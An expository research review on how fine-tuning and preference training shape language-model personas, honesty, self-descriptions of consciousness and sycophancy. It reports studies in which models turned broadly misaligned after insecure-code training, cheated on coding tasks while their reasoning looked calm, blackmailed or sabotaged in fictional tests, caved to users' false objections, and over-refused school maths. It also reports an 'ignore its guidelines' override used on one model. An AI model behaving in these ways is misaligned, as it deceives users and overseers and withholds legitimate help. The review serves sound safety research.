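The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. The persona explanation is that a person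 who slips security flaws into someone's code is more likely than average to be malicious. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might.

Changing the prompt can change what the same answer implies. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. This method is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 on it and report that it prevents the broad misbehaviour even though the code is the same. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the same remedy for a model that learned to cheat. It compares learning to cheat unasked to a child learning to bully, and learning to cheat on request to a child learning to play a bully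 in a school play.

By the same reasoning, a developer might do less harm by rejecting clarifying questions only when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. The rejection would then be evidence that the Assistant follows instructions rather than that it is careless. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments changed the prompts only for answers that training encouraged.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the persona idea more directly by training models on stories whose characters behave in opposite ways. The models adopted the behaviour of the character who most resembled an AI assistant, even in the first turn of a conversation, though less often than in longer conversations. Each model was trained on both behaviours, so exposure alone can't explain which one it adopted.

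A model will act out a character only to a limited extent. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents claiming that Qwen3 holds some false belief. When the trained model was told that it was Qwen3, it asserted harmless falsehoods, such as errors about obscure biochemistry, moderately often, but dangerous ones much less often. The researchers call this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect plausible.

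### Two predictions about honesty

Marks and colleagues apply their model to what an assistant should tell users about itself, though here they offer only predictions, without experiments. In a case that *the persona selection model* labels "I don't know" against "I can't say", a developer wants to keep a system prompt confidential. The assistant could reply "I do not have a system prompt", or it could say that it can't disclose the contents. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is false. Marks and colleagues predict that training the Assistant to give the false reply would make it more willing to lie in general, so they recommend the second.

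A penalty doesn't specify what the model should do instead. A developer who only penalises leaks of the system prompt might get an honest refusal or a false denial, depending on which was already more likely. A rater who checks only for leaks would accept either.

The other case is training a model to say that it has no emotions while leaving it otherwise warm and personable. Assistants sometimes express frustration or joy without being specifically trained to. Marks and colleagues point out that most people would suspect a person who denied having emotions but otherwise seemed warm of hiding their feelings. They predict that the model would draw the same conclusion about the Assistant and make it less honest elsewhere. Penalising frustration with abusive users could have a similar effect, because the model might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it. Marks and colleagues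 also predict that a model trained to deny that it has moral status might come to portray the Assistant as resentful.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives this worry some indirect support. The researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence its behaviour. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. But the researchers didn't train a model to suppress emotional language, and they say only that such training "could" teach a model to mask its internal states.

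Even under the persona model, training a model to make a false denial may not give it a lying character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might teach it to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Users would be misled either way, but only the lying Alice would be a dishonest persona that could affect other answers.

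### Why developers discourage claims of consciousness

Claims of consciousness raise a harder version of the same problem, because nobody can check whether a model's denial is true. The main reason to discourage these claims is that users may believe them. Kim, Street and colleagues warn in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) that such claims can reinforce delusions in susceptible people. Users may also trust a chatbot too much or become too attached to it, and it may more easily manipulate someone who thinks it has feelings.

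In 2022, a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, a Google chatbot, told him that it deeply feared being switched off. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, uses the episode to ask when a model's statement about itself counts as evidence. Human writing is full of people describing their feelings, so a model trained to imitate it would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A user who treats those descriptions as testimony gives them too much weight.

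The same argument applies to denials, as Šekrst points out. A model trained to say it isn't conscious gives no new evidence by saying so. The case for discouraging claims of consciousness therefore rests on their effects on users, and doesn't require knowing that the claims are false.

### Effects on beliefs about animals and God

Discouraging these claims may also affect what a model says about other minds. Kim and colleagues studied safety-trained versions of three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models to rate how far various things have minds and feelings, and asked whether God exists. They compared these answers with the ones each model gave when its refusal mechanism was switched off, so their evidence about the effects of training is indirect.

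With refusals switched off, the models rated animals' minds 1.6 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale, attributed more consciousness to themselves and expressed more belief in God. Their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs didn't change significantly. Safety training thus seems to be associated with attributing less mind to animals and expressing less religious belief, but not with worse social reasoning.

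A July follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026), used the same three models and added a comparison in which the researchers made them more inclined to claim consciousness. The table shows average ratings of mind alongside those given by 500 people in the United States.

| Rated | Safety-trained model | Refusals switched off | Claims of consciousness encouraged | People |
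|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Robots and other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |

The safety-trained models gave clearly lower ratings than people did only for animals. Switching off refusals brought the animal rating closer to people's, but it also raised the ratings for chatbots, technology and natural things from about the same as people's to nearly two points higher. When the researchers encouraged claims of consciousness, the models rated robots almost as highly as humans. Part of the effect could therefore be a general shift towards high ratings rather than a return to a human view of animals.

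The change in religious belief was also small. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale when refusals were off. The March paper had reported a rise of 2.94 on the same survey question, although the two papers may have scored the answers differently. The follow-up also found that both changes moved the models' answers to 95 survey questions, on subjects such as religion, values and hope, closer to those of the American public.

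Switching off refusals changes much more than what a model says about consciousness. A model that readily declines personal questions might also give cautious ratings to anything contentious, including God, for reasons unrelated to its view of itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the models' statements about their own consciousness cause the other changes.

### How models describe themselves

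If denial were the industry's standard answer, a large survey should find it in almost every model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), a paper written with help from Claude, analysed about 40 conversations with each of 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and answered questions about the quality of its thinking as it wrote.

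At both the first and the last step, 84 of the 115 models denied having preferences or experiences in at most a quarter of their conversations. Only seven exceeded that rate at both steps. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family made these denials in 82% to 95% of conversations, while GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first step to 85% at the last. Such differences within one test suggest that the wording and format of a question greatly affect how models answer.

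DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe its own states can't be trusted to describe itself accurately on other matters. The survey doesn't test this, because it includes no training experiment and no separate measure of honesty. It also relies on one dataset and on AI judges, which sometimes label a statement of uncertainty as a denial. Models that denied preferences at the start were four to six times as likely to deny experience later, but a few models that denied everything would produce the same pattern.

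Šekrst tracked how one small model, OLMo 2 1B, described itself over the course of its training, using the intermediate versions its developers have published. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection of text similar to the model's pre-training data, and 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. Those conversations taught the model how to word denials of consciousness. Preference training with DPO then cut the share of answers that claimed consciousness from 25.2% to 12.4%, and raised the share that denied it from 44.0% to 61.2%.

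The model hadn't learned a consistent view of itself, however. When asked directly, the finished version denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25, compared with 3 of 25 before preference training. The finished version had also been through a further stage of reinforcement learning. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

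The finished model claimed consciousness in 8% of answers to direct questions when the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak were present, and in 32% when they were absent. The training seems to have taught it what to say as an assistant in an ordinary conversation, without changing how it described itself in other settings. A model with one billion parameters may be too small to have a stable persona. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also concludes that later training ties models only loosely to their default persona, and finds that conversations about a model's own workings often pull it away from that persona.

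### Four ways to answer questions about feelings

A developer who worries about both users and character has at least four options, and nobody has compared them in a controlled experiment.

Denial gives users the clearest warning against attachment, but its effect on the model's character depends on whether the model treats it as a lie. The persona model predicts dishonesty on the assumption that the Assistant otherwise seems human. But a language model's training data also describes calculators, search engines and simple chatbots, so the model might treat the denial as an accurate description of a machine. In that case, training on denials could make the Assistant colder without making it less honest.

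According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), the company had earlier trained models to deny being sentient or to avoid the subject. For Claude 3, it replaced this with a statement that sentience is hard to determine and that much uncertainty remains. It also trained Claude to want users to understand that it can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them, which discouraged the claim most likely to encourage attachment.

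Šekrst reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 constitution describing how Claude should behave, asks the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious rather than assert or deny it. In its work on emotion concepts, Anthropic also says that visible expressions of emotion are preferable to concealed ones. Expressing uncertainty has drawbacks too, because a lonely user may hear "nobody knows" as a hint that the answer is yes, and a model trained to hedge gives no better evidence about its consciousness than one trained to deny it.

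A disclosed stock answer tells the user that the status of AI emotions is unclear and that the developer trained the model to reply this way. It has the advantage of being transparent, as does admitting that a system prompt is confidential. Marks and colleagues find its effects hard to predict because hardly any character in pre-training data talks like this. They suggest first teaching the model that developers train models to give such answers.

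The last option is to intervene as little as possible. This avoids training the model to hide anything, but its expressions of emotion wouldn't necessarily be authentic. Marks and colleagues expect that the model would mostly imitate emotional language from pre-training, including language from earlier chatbots. Users would still be exposed to claims that nobody had checked.

On present evidence, the best default seems to be for a model to say it is unsure whether it has feelings. That statement is accurate either way, so the case for it doesn't depend on the persona model being right. When a user is at risk of delusion or dependence, a clearer statement about what the chatbot can't offer may be worth some harm to the model's character, especially since that harm is still only predicted.

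### Does the spillover need a persona?

The effects of training could also spread from self-description to other subjects because the model represents them similarly. "I am conscious" and "a dog is conscious" share a concept, so making a model less likely to say the first could also make it less likely to say the second, without any inference about character. Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. In Llama-3-8B, instruction tuning moved the internal direction for attributing minds further from the direction for safe answers, while the direction for reasoning about other people's beliefs hardly moved. But a persona could also explain these results, since a character who dismisses the idea of conscious machines might also doubt animal minds and God.

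That flexibility is a weakness of the persona model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* objected that it could have explained the opposite of emergent misalignment just as well, since incompetent programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones and insecure code should therefore mostly suggest incompetence. A reply pointed out that only the increase in the chance of malice matters. If one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious programmers are ten times as likely to write a given flaw, seeing the flaw raises the chance of malice tenfold, to about 1%, which is still low. This argument supports the direction of the prediction, but a theory that predicts only a direction is easy to fit to results afterwards.

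Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predict the size of the spillover from the distance between each test prompt and the harmful training data, without mentioning character. They measured this distance in the model's internal representation before training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training data as code instead of requests for advice, or the reverse, roughly halved the misbehaviour, although the content stayed the same. When the researchers told a model to act as an evil character, its harmfulness was not related to distance in this way, so they reject the idea that training switches the model to an evil persona.

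The correlation is less precise than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer. Their comparison is also stronger evidence against a sudden switch of persona than against a gradual one. A model might learn that the Assistant gives reckless advice, and apply that lesson most strongly where users ask for advice. Their account could also explain inoculation prompting, since a request for insecure code may be less similar to everyday prompts than an innocent request is.

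Nadaf tried to separate the two explanations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by locating internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one when their words are identical. Blocking these directions while training on bad advice cut broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untrained model produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show that only the spillover depended on a persona. When Nadaf trained the model on insecure code with either an innocent or an educational framing, the educational version gave more harmful answers (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), the opposite of what the persona model predicts.

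Other findings are compatible with either explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play across models, and weakened those for empathy and for being an assistant. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be narcissistic told the most deceptive lies, as narcissistic people did in a related study. Traits that occur together in people also occur together in text about people, so a model could learn the association without representing a whole character. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the rate of a trait in the training domain predicts its rate elsewhere, but this relationship doesn't identify the cause. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) relates the spread of a trait to how the persona evoked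 by the training context compares with the default persona, which researchers could vary.

An experiment to tell the explanations apart would have to change what a denial implies about the model's character while keeping the denial the same. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that AI systems have no feelings, and another that they have feelings but must hide them. They could then penalise claims of consciousness equally in both copies, ask each to rate animals' minds, and test its honesty on unrelated matters, such as whether it has a system prompt. If the model draws conclusions about its character, dishonesty should increase mainly in the second copy. If shared features are enough, ratings of animals' minds should fall in both copies, and honesty about the system prompt should hardly change in either.

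## Which choices in a preference dataset protect reasonable behaviour?

Developers can avoid training away some reasonable behaviour by checking, before training starts, what a model would learn from each rejected answer. They can ask whether the answer would be acceptable on its own, what is wrong with it, and whether that fault is the main difference between it and the preferred one. No published experiment seems to have tested these checks together, so the case for them rests on separate evidence about each.

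### Keep, rewrite, tie or drop

A preference dataset needs a separate rating for acceptability, like the ones Chua and colleagues collected in Malaysia. To identify the fault in an answer, a rater can try to complete the sentence "This answer is worse because..." with a fact about the answer, such as a wrong dose. If several raters complete it differently, the preference is probably a matter of taste.

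The two answers in a preference pair should differ mainly in the fault being corrected, because training can discourage anything that sets the rejected answer apart. If the rejected answer gives the wrong dose but is also the only one that mentions side effects, the model may learn to leave side effects out.

| Rejected answer acceptable alone? | Fault | Is the fault the main difference? | What to do |
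|---|---|---|---|
| No | Clear | Yes | Keep the pair |
| No | Clear | No | Rewrite an answer to isolate the fault |
| Yes | Small but real | Yes | Keep the pair, if similar answers win elsewhere |
| Yes | Small but real | No | Rewrite an answer, or mark a tie |
| Yes | None, or a matter of taste | – | Mark a tie |
| Raters can't tell | Unclear | – | Drop the pair |

Correcting only the faulty words in an answer makes the original and corrected versions more alike, and DPO may then lower the probability of both. The developer can use the CHES score to find such pairs and use the corrected answers for supervised fine-tuning instead.

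### Four pairs about repotting a plant

| The user asks | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to repot a plant | Answers plainly | Asks which plant it is | Rewrite |
| Whether to repot a fern | Gives advice on ferns | Asks which plant it is | Keep |
| Whether a plant can go into ordinary potting soil tonight | Asks which plant it is | Says yes | Keep |
| Whether to repot a plant | "Which plant do you have?" | "What kind of plant is it?" | Mark a tie |

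In the original pair, the raters objected to the delay. But only the rejected answer asks a question, so training on the pair would discourage asking questions. The developer could rewrite the chosen answer to give a general rule (repot when roots fill the pot) and then ask which plant the user has. Both answers would then ask a question, and the main difference would be whether the user gets some help immediately.

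When a user has already said their plant is a fern, it is fair for the dataset to mark a response that asks which plant they have as the rejected one. When a user is about to use ordinary potting soil and hasn't named the plant, asking is the better response, because that soil suits most houseplants but can rot an orchid's roots. Training on both kinds of prompt gives the model a chance to learn when to ask, instead of just asking less.

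### How much does the rejected answer matter?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers usually matters much more than that of the rejected ones. This suggests that developers may be able to remove doubtful rejections without weakening training much. They trained the openly published model Tülu-3-8B-SFT on several versions of UltraFeedback, using a reward model to measure the quality of the answers. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length.

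Raising the average score of the chosen answers by two to three points, while keeping the gap to the rejected answers about the same, improved the benchmark result by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the same chosen answers and lowering the score of the rejected ones by 1.6 to 3.2 points improved it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A developer can therefore often replace a reasonable rejected answer with a clearly faulty one with little loss in benchmark performance. But these benchmarks don't measure whether a model still asks useful questions, so they can't show how much reasonable behaviour each version preserved.

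Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give more weight to the contrast between the answers. They trained the same Tülu model on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original Tülu data, which came from much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge.

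Imitating weak answers didn't have this effect. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues removed answers by stronger models from UltraFeedback. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 64.5. The pairs evidently contained information that was missing from the chosen answers alone.

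A model can learn something even from a very small difference between the responses in a preference pair. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
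| DPO, three against three | 6.1 |

This limits the case for dropping pairs whose answers differ only slightly. An answer with two headings is acceptable, so a rule against rejecting acceptable answers would have discarded every useful pair here. But the trained model turned almost every word into a heading, because the pairs taught it to add headings without showing it how many were enough. Similarly, if many pairs slightly favour the answer without a clarifying question, a model could learn to stop asking clarifying questions altogether.

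In a larger comparison, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models. Gains from training grew with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Only two datasets made the Tülu model worse, and in both the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers fell together. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour, but they didn't test this explanation.

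A mild contrast is therefore worth keeping when the developer wants to teach the difference and would be happy to see the model exaggerate it. If both answers are better than what the model usually writes, training it to imitate the better one is probably safer. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning helped when the answers came from models stronger than the one being trained.

### Problems that no single pair reveals

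A preference pair can pass every check and still contribute to a harmful pattern. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer, then had the user object. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the training data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false objection. But in almost half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. Training on those pairs alone made the model give in more often, 35% of the time, while swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%.

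Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, so the pattern seems to be spread thinly across the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the rate at which the model gave in by less than half as much as DPO did. This suggests that the trained model learned to give in from the contrast between the two models more than from the chosen answers.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how such patterns arise. Suppose that one model writes all the chosen answers and shows some habit with probability $p_c$, while another writes all the rejected answers and shows it with probability $p_r$. Someone who looks only at the habit can then guess which answer won with accuracy

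$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the first model asks clarifying questions 10% of the time and the second 40%, the guess is right 65% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Curci and colleagues also got worse results from single pairs of models than Geng and colleagues. DPO on varied data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, but data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. For most of the models they trained, using more models to write the answers recovered part of the difference. The two studies trained different models on different prompts, so Geng and colleagues' success with one pair of Qwen models may not carry over to other settings.

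The strength of DPO makes even small imbalances important. Pan and colleagues derive the model that would minimise the DPO loss if chosen and rejected answers were independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an answer makes up 4% of the chosen answers to a prompt and 5% of the rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so the answer loses almost nine-tenths of its weight relative to one that is chosen and rejected equally often. Real training stops well short of this optimum.

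Developers should count how often a behaviour appears among the chosen and rejected answers, separately for each subject. Answers that ask the user a question might often be chosen in medicine and rejected in gardening, and a combined count would hide both patterns. It also helps to use several models to write the answers, and to test those models for habits such as sycophancy before using what they write.

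### Tie training

Marking two answers as a tie can save one of them from rejection, and tied pairs can also be useful as training data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers to the ordinary preference data. The answers in each pair differ in some accidental way, such as length, and one is randomly labelled as chosen. The DPO loss stays the same.

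Random labels might seem to add only noise, but they weaken accidental preferences because DPO pushes harder on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Suppose other training has taught the model to favour short answers, so that $\beta$ times the margin is 2 in favour of the short answer in a tie. If the short answer wins the draw, the weight on the update is 0.12. If the long answer wins, the weight is 0.88. Over many ties, the updates therefore reduce the preference for short answers. The average loss on a tie is

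$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)+\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

which is lowest when the margin $m$ is zero. Once the model has no preference, the updates cancel out on average.

DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so a margin of zero means the odds between the two answers are the same as before training. In the repotting example, if other pairs make the model ask less, ties between asking a question and giving a plain answer pull the odds back towards the original 40 to 35. For the same reason, ties can't remove a bias the reference model already had.

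Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Causal features determine how good an answer is, while spurious ones only happen to accompany good answers in the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that DPO generally gives weight to spurious features if these are more common in winning answers or correlated with causal features. This happens even with unlimited data and raters who care only about quality.

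Their theorem about ties states, in plain words, that adding ties makes the model rely less on spurious features, which limits the harm if those features stop accompanying good answers after release. In the simplest case, the weight on spurious features shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, $\lambda_0$ measures how much the two answers in an ordinary pair differ in spurious features, and $\sigma^2$ measures the same difference in ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the fraction is 0.375. If the answers in ties differ only as much as those in ordinary pairs, it is 0.75. Ties therefore work best when the two answers are equally good but differ a lot in spurious features.

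The proof assumes that margins stay small and that tied answers match in every causal feature, although Moya and colleagues say that near-ties have similar effects. It also assumes that spurious features don't influence the raters, which would be false if raters rejected questions because they were in a hurry.

To test the method on a language model, the researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby also correlated with quality. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

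| Correlation in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

Ties helped a great deal when the correlation changed and did no harm when it didn't. The model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed, which a leftover reliance on irrelevant details wouldn't explain. In a small neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under a reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%. Both experiments used artificial data, so the benefit for real preferences about tone or helpfulness is still unknown.

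Some ties are much more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model without ties, then selected the candidate ties on which it had the largest margins. A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect on average. On a similar hotel test with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis during training but fewer in the test, selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. Building reliable ties from natural data remains an open problem.

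*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a more forceful method, which marks the answer with the unwanted style as worse in every tied pair. It weights these pairs to cancel the style's average advantage in the rest of the data. This requires knowing which style to oppose. It would also be risky for clarifying questions, because too much weight could overcorrect a bias against asking and train the model to ask out of habit.

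Ties may also weaken a model's abilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Two variants of DPO that assign a probability to ties did not have this problem. A developer who adds ties should therefore check the model's main abilities as well as its biases.

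Training on ties also can't take a model beyond the most careful judgement available. One of the researchers agreed with this in a LessWrong discussion under *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, but said ties can reduce the model's reliance on features that fool a hasty judge. If the most careful judge also underrates clarifying questions, it will rarely mark them as ties with plain answers.

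Asking a question can also affect the quality of a response. On the prompt about potting soil, asking makes the response better, so a tie would train the model to be indifferent when it should ask. Ties between asking and answering are suitable only for prompts where either would do.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

A demonstration can give the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used demonstrations to correct serious misbehaviour. In fictional tests where Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

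The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in these transcripts but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a dataset almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

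A very different dataset worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude itself never had the chance to misbehave. Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

These results strongly favour careful answers over answers that merely avoid the wrong action. They are weaker evidence about the effect of including reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues also don't directly compare demonstrations with penalties by training one copy of the model on good responses and another against bad ones. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

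Demonstrations can also make a model lose reasonable behaviour. Supervised training on refusals, for example, made one model refuse school maths problems. Demonstrations should therefore include both asking for clarification and answering directly. If a user asks about potting soil without naming the plant, the response could explain that ordinary soil suits most houseplants but can rot an orchid's roots, and then ask which plant the user has. If the user says the plant is a fern, the response could simply answer. The explanation gives the model reasoning it can also apply to questions about medicines or software.

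### Testing both sides of a behaviour

To check whether training has removed too much of a behaviour, a developer needs pairs of similar prompts, with the behaviour wrong for one and right for the other. XSTest does this for refusals. In a pair for clarifying questions, the user could be about to put a plant in ordinary soil, and only one prompt would say that the plant is a fern. In another pair, the user could ask the model to delete old files, and only one prompt would name the folder.

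The two groups need separate scores. Suppose a model asks on 40% of the prompts where asking is unnecessary and 80% of those where it is necessary. The table compares two invented outcomes of training. The last column gives the share of correct decisions on a test where asking is unnecessary for four out of five prompts.

| | Asks when unnecessary | Asks when necessary | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
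| Before training | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| Asks less everywhere | 14% | 50% | 79% |
| Asks more selectively | 14% | 80% | 85% |

In the second row, the odds of asking have fallen by three quarters on every prompt. The overall score has risen by 15 points, but the model now misses half the cases where it should ask. Moya and colleagues similarly split their results in experiments with a small neural network, measuring accuracy separately when the spurious features pointed to the better answer and when they pointed to the worse one. With ordinary DPO, the two accuracies differed by about 70 percentage points.

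Developers should write these prompts before training, so that the results can't influence which cases they choose. The prompts should also cover subjects absent from the preference data, because a test that resembles the training data can give false reassurance. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like their tests reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in a broader, held-out assessment.

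A small test can miss a serious drop in how often the model asks necessary questions. With 100 prompts on which asking is necessary and one answer to each, a fall from 80% to 70% could be due to chance. With 400 prompts, the same fall is more than three times the standard error. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, because the most likely reply can stay the same even as the model becomes less likely to ask. The developer can set a limit in advance, such as a fall of at most five percentage points in how often the model asks, and reject any training run that exceeds it, even if the overall score has improved.

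## Which training objectives limit the loss?

After choosing the preference pairs, a developer can still reduce collateral loss by changing how training uses them. The simplest changes strengthen the push towards the chosen answer or weaken the push away from the rejected one. Others stop penalising rejected answers that have become rare, or exempt individual tokens from the penalty. All these changes can limit how far a penalty spreads, but none can correct a label that marked a reasonable answer as bad.

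### Two pushes and their weights

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that many preference losses differ less than their formulas suggest. If a loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, each training step moves the parameters along

$$d_w\,g_w-d_l\,g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients that raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The model and the data fix these two directions, so the choice of loss affects only the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$. In DPO the weights are always equal.

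Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive. A small step then lowers the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one if

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the gradients had lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, and DPO made both answers less likely. The band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one, while a ratio of 2 would raise both. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, so when two answers are nearly identical, few ratios would separate them, whatever the loss.

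Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. It lengthened training from about 11 to 11.4 hours for Mistral-7B, where only a small set of added parameters was trainable, and from 50 to 59 minutes for Pythia-410M, where all parameters were trainable.

The largest reported gains may be unreliable. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated model scored below chance on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, even though it solved school maths problems about as well as the other models. This suggests a fault in the training run or the testing. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, the gain was 0.5 points.

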